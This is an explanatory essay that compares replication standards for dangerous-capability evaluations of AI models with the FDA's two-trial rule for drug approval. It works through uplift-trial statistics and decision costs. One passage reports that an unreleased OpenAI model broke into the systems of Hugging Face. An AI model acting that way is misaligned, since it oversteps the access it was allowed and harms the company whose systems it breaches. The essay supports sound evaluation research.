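# How much independent replication a dangerous-capability evaluation needs before it drives decisions

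## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and what they decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models and a few government institutes run these tests on new models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice from an industry body of AI developers, covers a short list of concerns: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The results help a company decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

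Evaluators cannot safely test the harm itself, so they test stand-ins, such as a laboratory skill that a weapon-maker would need, and infer the danger from the results. This inference depends on a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, what steps they would take, and which step currently stops them. If the threat model is wrong about which skill matters, even a perfect measurement of that skill is of little use, and repeating it does not help.

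### Three kinds of evaluation

Automated evaluations are the cheapest. Some are question sets, such as LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research tasks. Others are agent tasks, in which the model has to act using tools. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model must retrieve a string of text that evaluators have hidden on a target computer. A second AI model usually marks open-ended answers against a rubric that experts wrote. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, partly because such tests do not mirror how people really use a model.

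In expert red-teaming, a specialist works directly with the model to test how much help it will give. The specialist may follow a fixed scenario step by step, or start from a broad goal, such as the institute's example "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. This method reveals behaviour that prewritten questions don't cover, but it takes a lot of skilled labour, and the institute noted that its staff usually tested each scenario only once.

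An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. Researchers might recruit novices, give them all internet access, give half of them the model as well, and count how many in each group manage to grow a harmless bacterium from a written protocol. Of the three kinds of evaluation, this one most directly measures what decision-makers want to know about misuse by novices. But uplift trials are slow and hard to design, and the results of the published biology trials do not all agree.

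The institute's pilot scheme applied these methods in tiers. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including reporting. Manual testing followed only if a result was worrying or surprising, and took another week or two. Only a worrying result from manual testing led to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial, which could take several weeks.

### Elicitation

A model's score depends on how hard the evaluators work to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They may reword the instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, get around its safeguards, or build software that gives it web access and repeated attempts. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match the best performance a motivated user might get from a model.

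In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, admitted in its public safety policy log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

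Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. A larger sample does not correct for this, because it makes the estimate more precise but still too low. Conversely, evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overstate what the model can do, which is why the institute used separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

### Capability thresholds and the decisions attached to them

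A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven addressed drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. California law now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

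The thresholds are mostly described in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Experts and executives therefore have to judge whether test results meet the threshold before acting on them.

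An evaluation result can lead to four decisions, the simplest of which is release. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Concluding that a model reaches none of these levels is therefore enough, under the framework, to allow its release. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to trigger a closer look before a model reaches one.

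Evaluation results can also lead a developer to release a model only with safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must be in place even during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

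A developer can also restrict access, so that only vetted users get the riskiest functions, or it can pause. At least one developer has loosened its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has committed to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

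OpenAI made most of these decisions within a month over a single model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also halted some training for two weeks that summer, partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

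OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that by 1 September, more testing had convinced it that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards (*Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers was to be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Restricting a model has drawbacks even when the evaluation is right. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

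### How one trial can mislead

A danger finding is a result indicating that the model has the dangerous capability. A safety finding is a result indicating that it lacks the capability or falls short of the threshold. A false alarm is a danger finding about a model that lacks the capability, and a miss is a safety finding about a model that has it.

An invented uplift trial shows how chance alone produces both. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory procedure. It randomly assigns 100 novices to two groups, or arms, of 50. Ten of the 50 novices with only the internet succeed (20%), compared with 20 of the 50 who also have the model (40%).

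The gap is 20 points, but some of it could be luck, since the more able novices may have landed in the same arm. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference. Here the standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03. A result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below the significance level, a cut-off that the researchers choose beforehand, by convention 0.05. Suppose the developer counts any significant result with the model's arm ahead, including this one, as a danger finding and any other result as a safety finding.

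The calculation behind the 3% figure assumes that the model makes no difference, so it cannot give the probability that the model is harmless.

A confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval here is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.20 ± 0.175,

or roughly 2.5 to 37.5 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The lower end of this one lies well under the 10-point threshold. The trial is decent evidence that the model helps somewhat, and weaker evidence that it helps enough to matter under the developer's own rule.

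Suppose that 16 people in the model's arm had succeeded instead of 20. The gap would be 12 points, with a p-value of about 0.17 and an interval from about −5 to 29 points. The developer's rule would treat this as a safety finding, but the data are consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles the novices' success rate.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. For this trial, with a true success rate of 20% on the internet alone, the usual normal approximation gives these chances:

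| True success rate with the model | True effect | Chance of a danger finding | Chance of a safety finding | Which result is the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 2.5% | 97.5% | danger finding (false alarm) |
| 25% | 5 points, below threshold | 9% | 91% | danger finding (false alarm) |
| 30% | 10 points, at threshold | 21% | 79% | safety finding (miss) |
| 40% | 20 points | 59% | 41% | safety finding (miss) |
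| 50% | 30 points | 89% | 11% | safety finding (miss) |

(The top row has 2.5% and not 5% because half of the significant flukes would show the model's arm doing worse.)

The trial would rarely produce a false alarm, but it would often miss a dangerous model. A model exactly at the threshold would be found safe nearly four times in five. The developer would need about 82 people in each arm to detect a 20-point effect with 80% power, and about 290 to detect a 10-point effect. The table covers only chance errors. If the researchers gave the novices a badly set-up version of the model, the true effect in the trial would also be smaller than the one a determined user could get.

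### Three things people call replication

Sometimes replication means that the same team runs the same test again, with new participants or new answers from the model. This reduces the effect of chance, but it repeats every flaw in the task, the marking or the elicitation.

Replication can also mean that another team repeats the test from the same protocol. The second team may catch mistakes in how the first team ran the test, and may not have the same stake in the result. But it will repeat any fault in the test itself. If the questions leaked into the model's training data, for example, the second team will get the same inflated score.

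Another team can answer the same question with a different test. If the results agree, the evidence is stronger than if the team had repeated the original test, because the conclusion no longer depends on one test. But disagreement is harder to interpret, since the two tests may have measured different things.

Astra fits none of these exactly. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. The new test addressed the worry about contamination, which rerunning the original benchmark could not have done, even if outsiders had run it. However, OpenAI built, ran and interpreted the new test itself.

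External review differs from replication. Anthropic commits to external review of its risk reports in some circumstances, such as when a report covers a model past its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that matters to the assessment. The reviewers judge whether the information is adequate and the reasoning sound, but they do not have to rerun the evaluations.

Judging by how the frameworks arrange the work, most results that drive these decisions come from a single round of testing by the developer shortly before a release, though none of the frameworks includes a count. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment and brings in outside parties where it considers that appropriate. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and one designated officer make the final determination. Under tiered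 testing, a worrying result leads to more tests and a reassuring one usually ends testing, so a dangerous capability missed at the first stage may never be tested for again.

Drug regulators have argued for decades over the two-trial rule, which requires two separate trials to each reach statistical significance before a drug is approved. A similar question for AI models is how much repetition, and of what kind, is needed before a danger finding justifies restricting or pausing a model, and before a safety finding justifies releasing one. The requirements may differ for the two kinds of finding.

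## The two-trial rule in drug approval and the move to one

A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. For decades the agency generally expected two separate clinical trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders announced that one trial, backed by other evidence, would be enough by default. The announcement reopened an old argument about what a second trial is for.

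### How two trials became the rule

Until 1962, federal law required drug makers to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The amendments also required makers to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. The law defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, good enough for such experts to conclude fairly that the drug does what its label claims (quoted in the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, 2026).

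An adequate and well-controlled trial separates the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients improve or seem to improve. Its requirements include a proper comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments, and a reliable measure of how patients fare.

The definition gives no number, but it uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA generally took to mean two. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" as substantial evidence if the agency judges them sufficient. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that the second trial has since been the agency's practice, not a legal requirement.

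In its 1998 guidance on the new law, the FDA explained why it still usually wanted a second trial. One reason was that about one useless drug in 40 will pass a single trial by luck. The other reasons apply to a trial of any size. A trial may have an unnoticed bias. Results from one hospital may depend on local habits of diagnosis, diet or treatment, and not hold elsewhere. And occasionally an investigator commits fraud. A second trial at other sites, run by other investigators, is unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

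The FDA preferred to call this "independent substantiation" rather than "replication". It argued that an exact repeat was only one way to support a result, and sometimes a poor one, because it would share any bias in the original trial's design.

Under terms European regulators set in 2001, a company could apply with a single pivotal trial, the trial on which the case for approval mainly rests. The trial had to be "exceptionally compelling", with statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader. The regulators also wanted a biologically plausible hypothesis, consistent results across groups of patients, and no single hospital dominating the outcome. Australia adopted the same guideline. These conditions largely match the FDA's 1998 concerns. A stricter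 p-value guards against chance, and consistency across hospitals guards against local effects. It is harder to see how one trial could guard against a bias in its own design.

### How many approvals already rested on one trial

By 2026 most new drugs in the United States were reaching the market on a single trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) covers all the novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The share with three or more trials fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024. The share with only one trial was 76.5% in 2021 and 69.4% in 2024.

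The best European figure is older and comes from a study by two employees of the Danish drug maker Lundbeck, reported in Mezher (2017), *Nearly Half of Recent EU Approvals Based on a Single Pivotal Study*. They found that 45% of EU marketing authorisations granted from 2012 to 2016 rested on one pivotal trial, a figure they called "surprisingly high". So single-trial approvals were not rare in the EU, even though the European conditions read as conditions for an exception.

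Kaplan sees the American trend as cause for concern about the strength of the evidence, but a count of trials cannot show whether drugs approved on one trial worked less often than others. A simple comparison of the two groups would mislead, because many of the single-trial drugs treat cancers or rare diseases, for which a second trial can be hard to run or to justify ethically.

### The case for a single trial

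*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) sets out the new policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At the time, Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products, but both have since left.

They accept the statistical case for two trials. They calculate that, for a drug that does nothing, a second trial cuts the chance of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because the company has to be lucky twice. But they argue that this protection mattered most when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked. A modern company usually knows which molecule in the body its drug should act on, and it can check whether the drug reaches that target and whether the expected changes in blood chemistry follow. If both happen, a positive trial is less likely to be a fluke.

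Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. The biology was well understood, and the benefit was so large that national statistics later showed a visible fall in deaths from the disease. But imatinib is an easy case, which they picked with hindsight, and few drugs have effects that large. A second trial is most useful for a drug with a modest benefit, where luck or a slight bias could account for the whole result.

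Prasad and Makary also argue that the number of trials is a poor measure of quality. If the comparison group receives an outdated treatment, or the researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data, several trials can all be wrong. They expect FDA reviewers to examine one trial more thoroughly than they could examine two. This prediction is plausible, but the article offers no data on it.

Prasad and Makary also argue from cost, citing estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, which may take years. They predict that cheaper development will bring a surge of new drugs and weaken one of the industry's justifications for high prices. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) expresses doubt that a surge will follow and suggests that the FDA's leaders have merely named an existing practice. Prasad and Makary anticipated this second objection.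 They reply that defaults strongly influence what people and institutions do, and that companies had been unsure when one trial would suffice.

The article lists exceptions under which the FDA may still ask for a second trial. These apply if the drug has a vague or nonspecific mechanism, if the trial has some limitation, or if the trial measured an outcome that is unstable, short-term or a surrogate. A surrogate is a measurement, such as a blood count, that stands in for what patients care about, such as survival. Imatinib, the article's best example, was approved on a surrogate, so it falls under one of these exceptions, and only the strength of the biology would have spared it a second trial. Much depends on how reviewers apply the exceptions, which analysts at the bank RBC called "a key unknown", according to BioSpace's *It's Official*.

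### The draft guidance of June 2026

Four months later the FDA published its revised draft guidance, which is stricter than the article. It describes two main ways to get approval with one trial, and in both, a weakness in one part of the evidence has to be offset by stronger evidence elsewhere.

A company can combine one sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects this evidence to come from other well-controlled trials on a closely related question. For example, a company testing a drug as an initial treatment for a cancer may already have shown that it works against an advanced form of the same cancer. Trials of similar drugs can also count if the drugs work by the same mechanism and have shown consistent effects. In these cases there is still more than one trial, but the others test a related disease or drug.

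If a company has no strong confirmatory evidence, its single trial must be "highly persuasive". The FDA expects such a trial to have most of the following features:

- It enrols a broad range of patients at many sites and compares the drug with current standard care.
- It measures something that clearly matters, such as death or irreversible harm, and is large enough to detect an effect convincingly.
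- The benefit is large enough to matter, and the statistics leave little room for chance.
- Other outcomes chosen in advance point the same way, as do the results for different groups of patients.
- Few patients drop out, and the conclusion survives reasonable changes to the assumptions behind the analysis.

The early-phase evidence that justified starting a trial like this may be enough to confirm its result. That evidence typically includes laboratory work on the drug's mechanism and small studies of the dose.

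The draft also ties the significance level to how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. Companies commonly use a one-sided level of 0.025, which lets through 2.5% of useless drugs. The FDA warns that this level may not limit false positives enough for a single trial when scientists poorly understand the disease or the drug's mechanism. If most drugs entering trials are useless, false positives can make up a large share of the successes even when only a small percentage of useless drugs pass. The FDA may accept a looser level for a rare, deadly disease without a treatment, where a delay could lead to deaths.

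The agency gives no method for estimating the prior probability and no table matching probabilities to significance levels, leaving both to early discussions with each company. It allows Bayesian analysis, in which the company specifies a prior probability and updates it with the trial data, but it wants to agree on the prior with the company at the design stage.

Here the draft differs from Prasad and Makary's article, which lists mechanistic science, animal studies and real-world data together as possible confirmation for a single trial. In the draft, biological evidence about mechanism is enough alongside a highly persuasive trial. If the trial is merely sound, the draft accepts such evidence mainly in special circumstances, such as severe or rare diseases, and only when the disease is well understood and the drug acts directly on its cause.

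The FDA also removed its 2019 draft's passage on when one trial could be legally and scientifically equivalent to two. A comparison of the two drafts by AMR.Solutions (2026) shows that the earlier one had a heading for a single large trial across many hospitals that could provide substantial evidence. The FDA explained that the passage may have caused confusion, since the law requires confirmatory evidence whenever a company relies on one trial, even a large one.

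In the draft, the FDA still makes a case for two trials and, as in its 1998 guidance, prefers different designs to an exact repeat. It may recommend another trial when, for example, the first left out some of the patients who will take the drug or was too small to judge the drug's safety, but the company can propose a better single trial instead. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify a second trial.

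The document is not yet final. The FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and Clinical Supply Leader still described it as a draft on 3 December 2026, ten weeks after the comment period closed. The agency plans to withdraw the 1998 guidance once it finalises the new document.

### Objections to the new default

Some early criticism concerned procedure. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported that former top FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA had announced the change in a journal article months before issuing the draft guidance.

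*Redefining Regulatory Proof*, by Lega, Provencher and colleagues, argues that the case for one trial does not fully account for how plausible the drug was beforehand or how much power the trial had, both of which affect the risk of a false positive. Prasad and Makary do appeal to plausibility, since their whole argument is that modern drugs are more likely to work, but they don't quantify it. Reviewers who are impressed by a drug's mechanism could therefore lower the bar without saying by how much. The June draft partly meets this objection by making the significance level depend on prior probability. Without a method for setting that probability, two review teams could still reach different answers about the same drug.

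Prasad and Makary present their reform alongside a new FDA effort to collect robust data on drugs already on the market. Lega and colleagues reply that evidence gathered after approval seldom restores the security of an independent replication. They regard replication as a structural safeguard against fragile results and results that do not apply to other patients, as well as against luck.

*From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 paper on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), reports that more than half of people with the disease would be excluded from the major trials of its treatments, so the results may not apply to them. The paper accepts a single randomised trial only if the trial is internally sound, has a low risk of bias, and finds a large benefit with a narrow confidence interval. Otherwise it calls for replication or stronger evidence after approval. Its conditions for accepting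 a single trial are close to the FDA's own description of a highly persuasive trial, so for COPD the practical disagreement may be smaller than the headlines suggested.

The leaders of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position", Clinical Supply Leader reports. The EMA has accepted single-trial applications for 25 years, so it objects only to making them the default. According to *From Signal to Certainty*, the EMA puts more weight than the FDA on confirmation through replication or several converging lines of evidence. Under the European approach, the company has to justify relying on one trial, a burden that the American default may shift to the regulator if Arnold & Porter are right.

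A second trial also protects against a botched one, a benefit that has nothing to do with whether the drug works. Clinical Supply Leader gives an example in which each trial has a 4% chance that a supply failure, such as a drug shipment getting too warm, will seriously compromise its data. If two trials fail independently, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, compared with 4% for a single trial. The 4% is invented, and two trials that share a supplier could easily fail together.

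Prasad and Makary respond to the charge of lowering standards by saying that the FDA approved drugs that later proved ineffective or unsafe even when it asked for two trials. That is true, but it doesn't show that the FDA would approve no more such drugs if it asked for only one. Their stronger argument is that several badly designed trials can all mislead, but this supports making the second trial better and different at least as much as it supports dropping it.

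### Aducanumab: two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, shows what a second trial can reveal. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, at the same time, with the same design and about 1,640 patients each. Patients with early Alzheimer's received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, on which higher scores are worse.

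In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials, because an interim analysis had predicted that neither would succeed. Months later, after analysing a larger set of data, the company announced that EMERGE had in fact succeeded. It reported these results:

| Trial | Dose | Difference from placebo, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | high | −0.39 (95% interval −0.69 to −0.09) | 0.012 |
| EMERGE | low | −0.26 | 0.09 |
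| ENGAGE | high | +0.03 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.33) | 0.83 |
| ENGAGE | low | −0.18 | 0.23 |

(Negative numbers favour the drug.)

In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients declined very slightly more than those on placebo, and the confidence interval excludes a benefit as large as the one EMERGE found. If the drug's true effect were the same in both trials, high-dose results this far apart would occur by chance only about one time in 20. Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives a benefit of about 0.18 points with a p-value of about 0.10, which suggests the drug may help a little or not at all.

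Biogen attributed the two trials' different results to dosing. Partway through, it had raised the dose for patients with a gene variant common in Alzheimer's disease, and more of the patients in EMERGE than in the other trial had joined late enough to receive the full course. This could be right, but Biogen arrived at the explanation after seeing the results. The FDA's clinical reviewers were largely persuaded, but its statistical reviewer was not. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven who responded, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

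The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, treating the removal of amyloid as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. The EMA's expert committee recommended refusing the drug that December, and in 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the follow-up trial that the FDA had required, so it remains unclear whether aducanumab works.

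If Biogen had run only EMERGE, it would have had a significant result on an outcome that matters to patients, a plausible mechanism, and brain scans showing that the drug did what its designers intended. This is close to the package Prasad and Makary describe. The June draft might have required stronger evidence, since many earlier Alzheimer's drugs had failed and the prior probability of success was low. With only ENGAGE, Biogen would probably have dropped the drug in 2019.

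Aducanumab cleared amyloid in both trials, so the brain scans showed that the drug hit its target but not whether this helped patients. Only the second trial gave reason to doubt that it did. Under the June draft, a well-run trial that finds no effect and rules out a meaningful one can call a positive trial into question, unless there is a "clear and compelling explanation" for the difference. The draft does not define such an explanation, and the FDA's own reviewers had disagreed about whether Biogen's qualified.

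### What can stand in for a second trial

Everyone in this dispute wants a trial's result corroborated before a drug is approved, but they disagree about which kinds of evidence can replace a second trial. Prasad and Makary want corroboration from biology, related drugs and other data, while Lega and colleagues want most of it to come from another trial.

The FDA's 1998 reasons help to sort the candidates. Knowing a drug's mechanism makes a positive result less likely to be luck, because it raises the prior odds that the drug works. It does much less to expose bias or fraud, since a drug with a well-understood mechanism can still be tested in a badly run trial. A well-controlled trial in a related disease protects against more of these failures, if different people ran it and it did not repeat the same flaws. A very large trial at many sites reduces the influence of luck and of any one hospital,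 but all its sites share one design and any flaws in it.

No one yet knows how much protection the FDA gives up by dropping the second trial. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often drugs approved on one trial and drugs approved on two later proved ineffective, and adjust for differences between the diseases the drugs treat.

AI developers also have substitutes for a repeat test, such as results for earlier models in the same family or scores on related tasks. These can make a surprising result more or less believable. But their agreement with it would prove little if the developer used the same weak elicitation throughout.

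The two-trial rule also guards mainly against approving drugs that do not work. A drug company wins approval by showing that its drug has an effect, whereas an AI developer usually clears a model for release by showing that a dangerous effect is absent or small. The rule was not designed to test that second kind of claim.

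## Deciding which mistake costs more

Requiring two positive trials before a company can sell a drug protects patients from useless drugs. The same requirement would delay protection from a dangerous AI model, because a positive result in a dangerous-capability evaluation leads the developer to restrict the model. The model would stay in use until a second team had confirmed the danger.

Releasing a model because of a safety finding is the AI decision that most resembles drug approval. In both cases a company presents evidence for its own product, and the public bears much of the harm if the evidence is wrong. The most natural equivalent of the two-trial rule would be to require two safety findings before release.

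A finding that a model is safe is also harder to establish than a finding of danger, because weak elicitation can hide what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They make an exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to draw out the model's abilities better than likely attackers could. A completed task proves that a model has the ability, though an uplift trial may still indicate danger by chance.

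### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has the dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which here means restricting a harmless model, and M the cost of a miss, which means releasing a dangerous one. If correct decisions cost nothing, restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and releasing it has an expected cost of pM. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

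pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm (M = 20F), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If M = 100F, it is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose p is 3%. With M = 20F, the expected harm is 0.6F from releasing the model and 0.97F from restricting it, so the developer should release it. With M = 100F, the expected harm from releasing it rises to 3F, so the developer should restrict it.

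The threshold applies to the probability that the model is dangerous, not to a trial's p-value. That probability depends on both the trial results and how likely the danger seemed beforehand, and the number of results needed to cross the threshold has to be calculated separately. If experts put the chance at 10% before any testing and M = 20F, the developer should restrict the model without waiting for a trial, and only a finding that the model is safe could change that decision.

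Different restrictions have different thresholds. Suppose that vetting the users of one risky function costs F if the model is harmless, pausing the whole model costs 10F, and either would prevent harm worth 100F if the model is dangerous. The developer should start vetting users when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, passes 1%, but prefer a pause to doing nothing only when p passes about 9%.

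The invented uplift trial with 50 novices in each arm shows how costly the drug rule could be. Suppose that one model in ten raises the novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, that the others make no difference, and that M = 20F. One trial then gives a danger finding for 59% of the dangerous models and 2.5% of the harmless ones. If a second trial errs independently of the first, and the trials themselves cost nothing, the policies compare as follows:

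| Policy | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models released | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 0% | 100% | 2.00F |
| Restrict every model, without testing | 100% | 0% | 0.90F |
| Restrict after one danger finding in one trial | 2.5% | 41% | 0.84F |
| Restrict only after two danger findings in two trials | 0.06% | 65% | 1.30F |
| Release only after two safety findings in two trials | 4.9% | 17% | 0.38F |

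Restricting a model only after two trials find danger has a higher expected loss than restricting every model without testing. Requiring two trials to find a model safe before leaving it unrestricted has less than half the expected loss of relying on one trial. The policies differ this much because M and F are unequal. If they were equal, all three testing policies would have expected losses between 0.06F and 0.07F.

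### How drug regulators act on signs of harm

Drug regulators already require less evidence of harm than of benefit. The FDA's labelling rules (2012) require substantial evidence of effectiveness for every use listed on a drug's label. But a company must add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with a significant hazard, even if nobody has definitely established the cause. For boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, serious harm to animals can be enough when there are no clinical data. Public Citizen's *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* argues that companies should be free to add warnings on even weaker evidence.

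Regulators and companies also withdraw drugs without waiting for trials. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, recorded the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 71% of the drugs, that evidence was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. For only 7%, it was a randomised trial or a systematic review. The share withdrawn on case reports fell to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that group contained only 26 drugs.

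The evidence was weaker for drugs linked to deaths. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) found that 79 of 95 withdrawals of these drugs rested on case reports. They think regulators often applied the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious threat before science has fully established the cause. Even so, nearly half of the withdrawals of drugs launched after 1950 came more than two years after the first reported death.

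These figures show what regulators did, but not whether their decisions were right. Onakpoya and colleagues counted only withdrawn drugs, so their data don't show how many similar reports were false. They note that some withdrawals remain controversial. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

### Ruling out a stated amount of harm

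The FDA has also required companies to show that a harm is small, which is close to what a safety finding has to do. *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), its guidance on new drugs for type 2 diabetes, addressed the worry that a drug could lower blood sugar and still damage the heart. The agency asked companies to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug with the rate in a comparison group. The first rate divided by the second is the risk ratio, so a ratio of 1.3 means a 30% higher rate on the drug.

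Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, the company generally needed no further heart trial.

The FDA let a company pool its existing trials or run one large trial, rather than insisting on two, provided the confidence interval was narrow enough. The agency also looked at the best estimate, and a ratio of 1.5 would not have reassured it even if the upper end of the interval was under 1.8. It wanted older and sicker patients in the trials because they were likely to take the drug and would have more of the events the trials needed to count.

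Ruling out a small increase in risk takes far more data than ruling out a large one. If a drug has no effect on the heart and the groups are equal in size, the usual approximation gives a company a 90% chance of ruling out a hazard ratio of 1.8 or higher once about 122 patients have had an event. Ruling out a ratio of 1.3 or higher takes about 611.

Under a rule like this, the invented uplift trial could hardly ever produce a safety finding. Its threshold was a rise of 10 percentage points. If 10 of 50 novices succeeded in each arm, the observed gap would be zero, but the 95% interval would still reach almost 16 points. If the model gave no help, the developer would need about 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point rise.

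The FDA withdrew the diabetes guidance in March 2020. None of the heart trials reviewed by then had found a higher risk of events caused by blocked arteries, and some had found a lower risk. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, such results led the agency to approve drugs including Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with diabetes.

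The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced the guidance, dropped the uniform limits. It asked instead for a minimum amount of safety data, including 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. The agency may still ask a company to rule out a particular level of risk if earlier data raise a concern.

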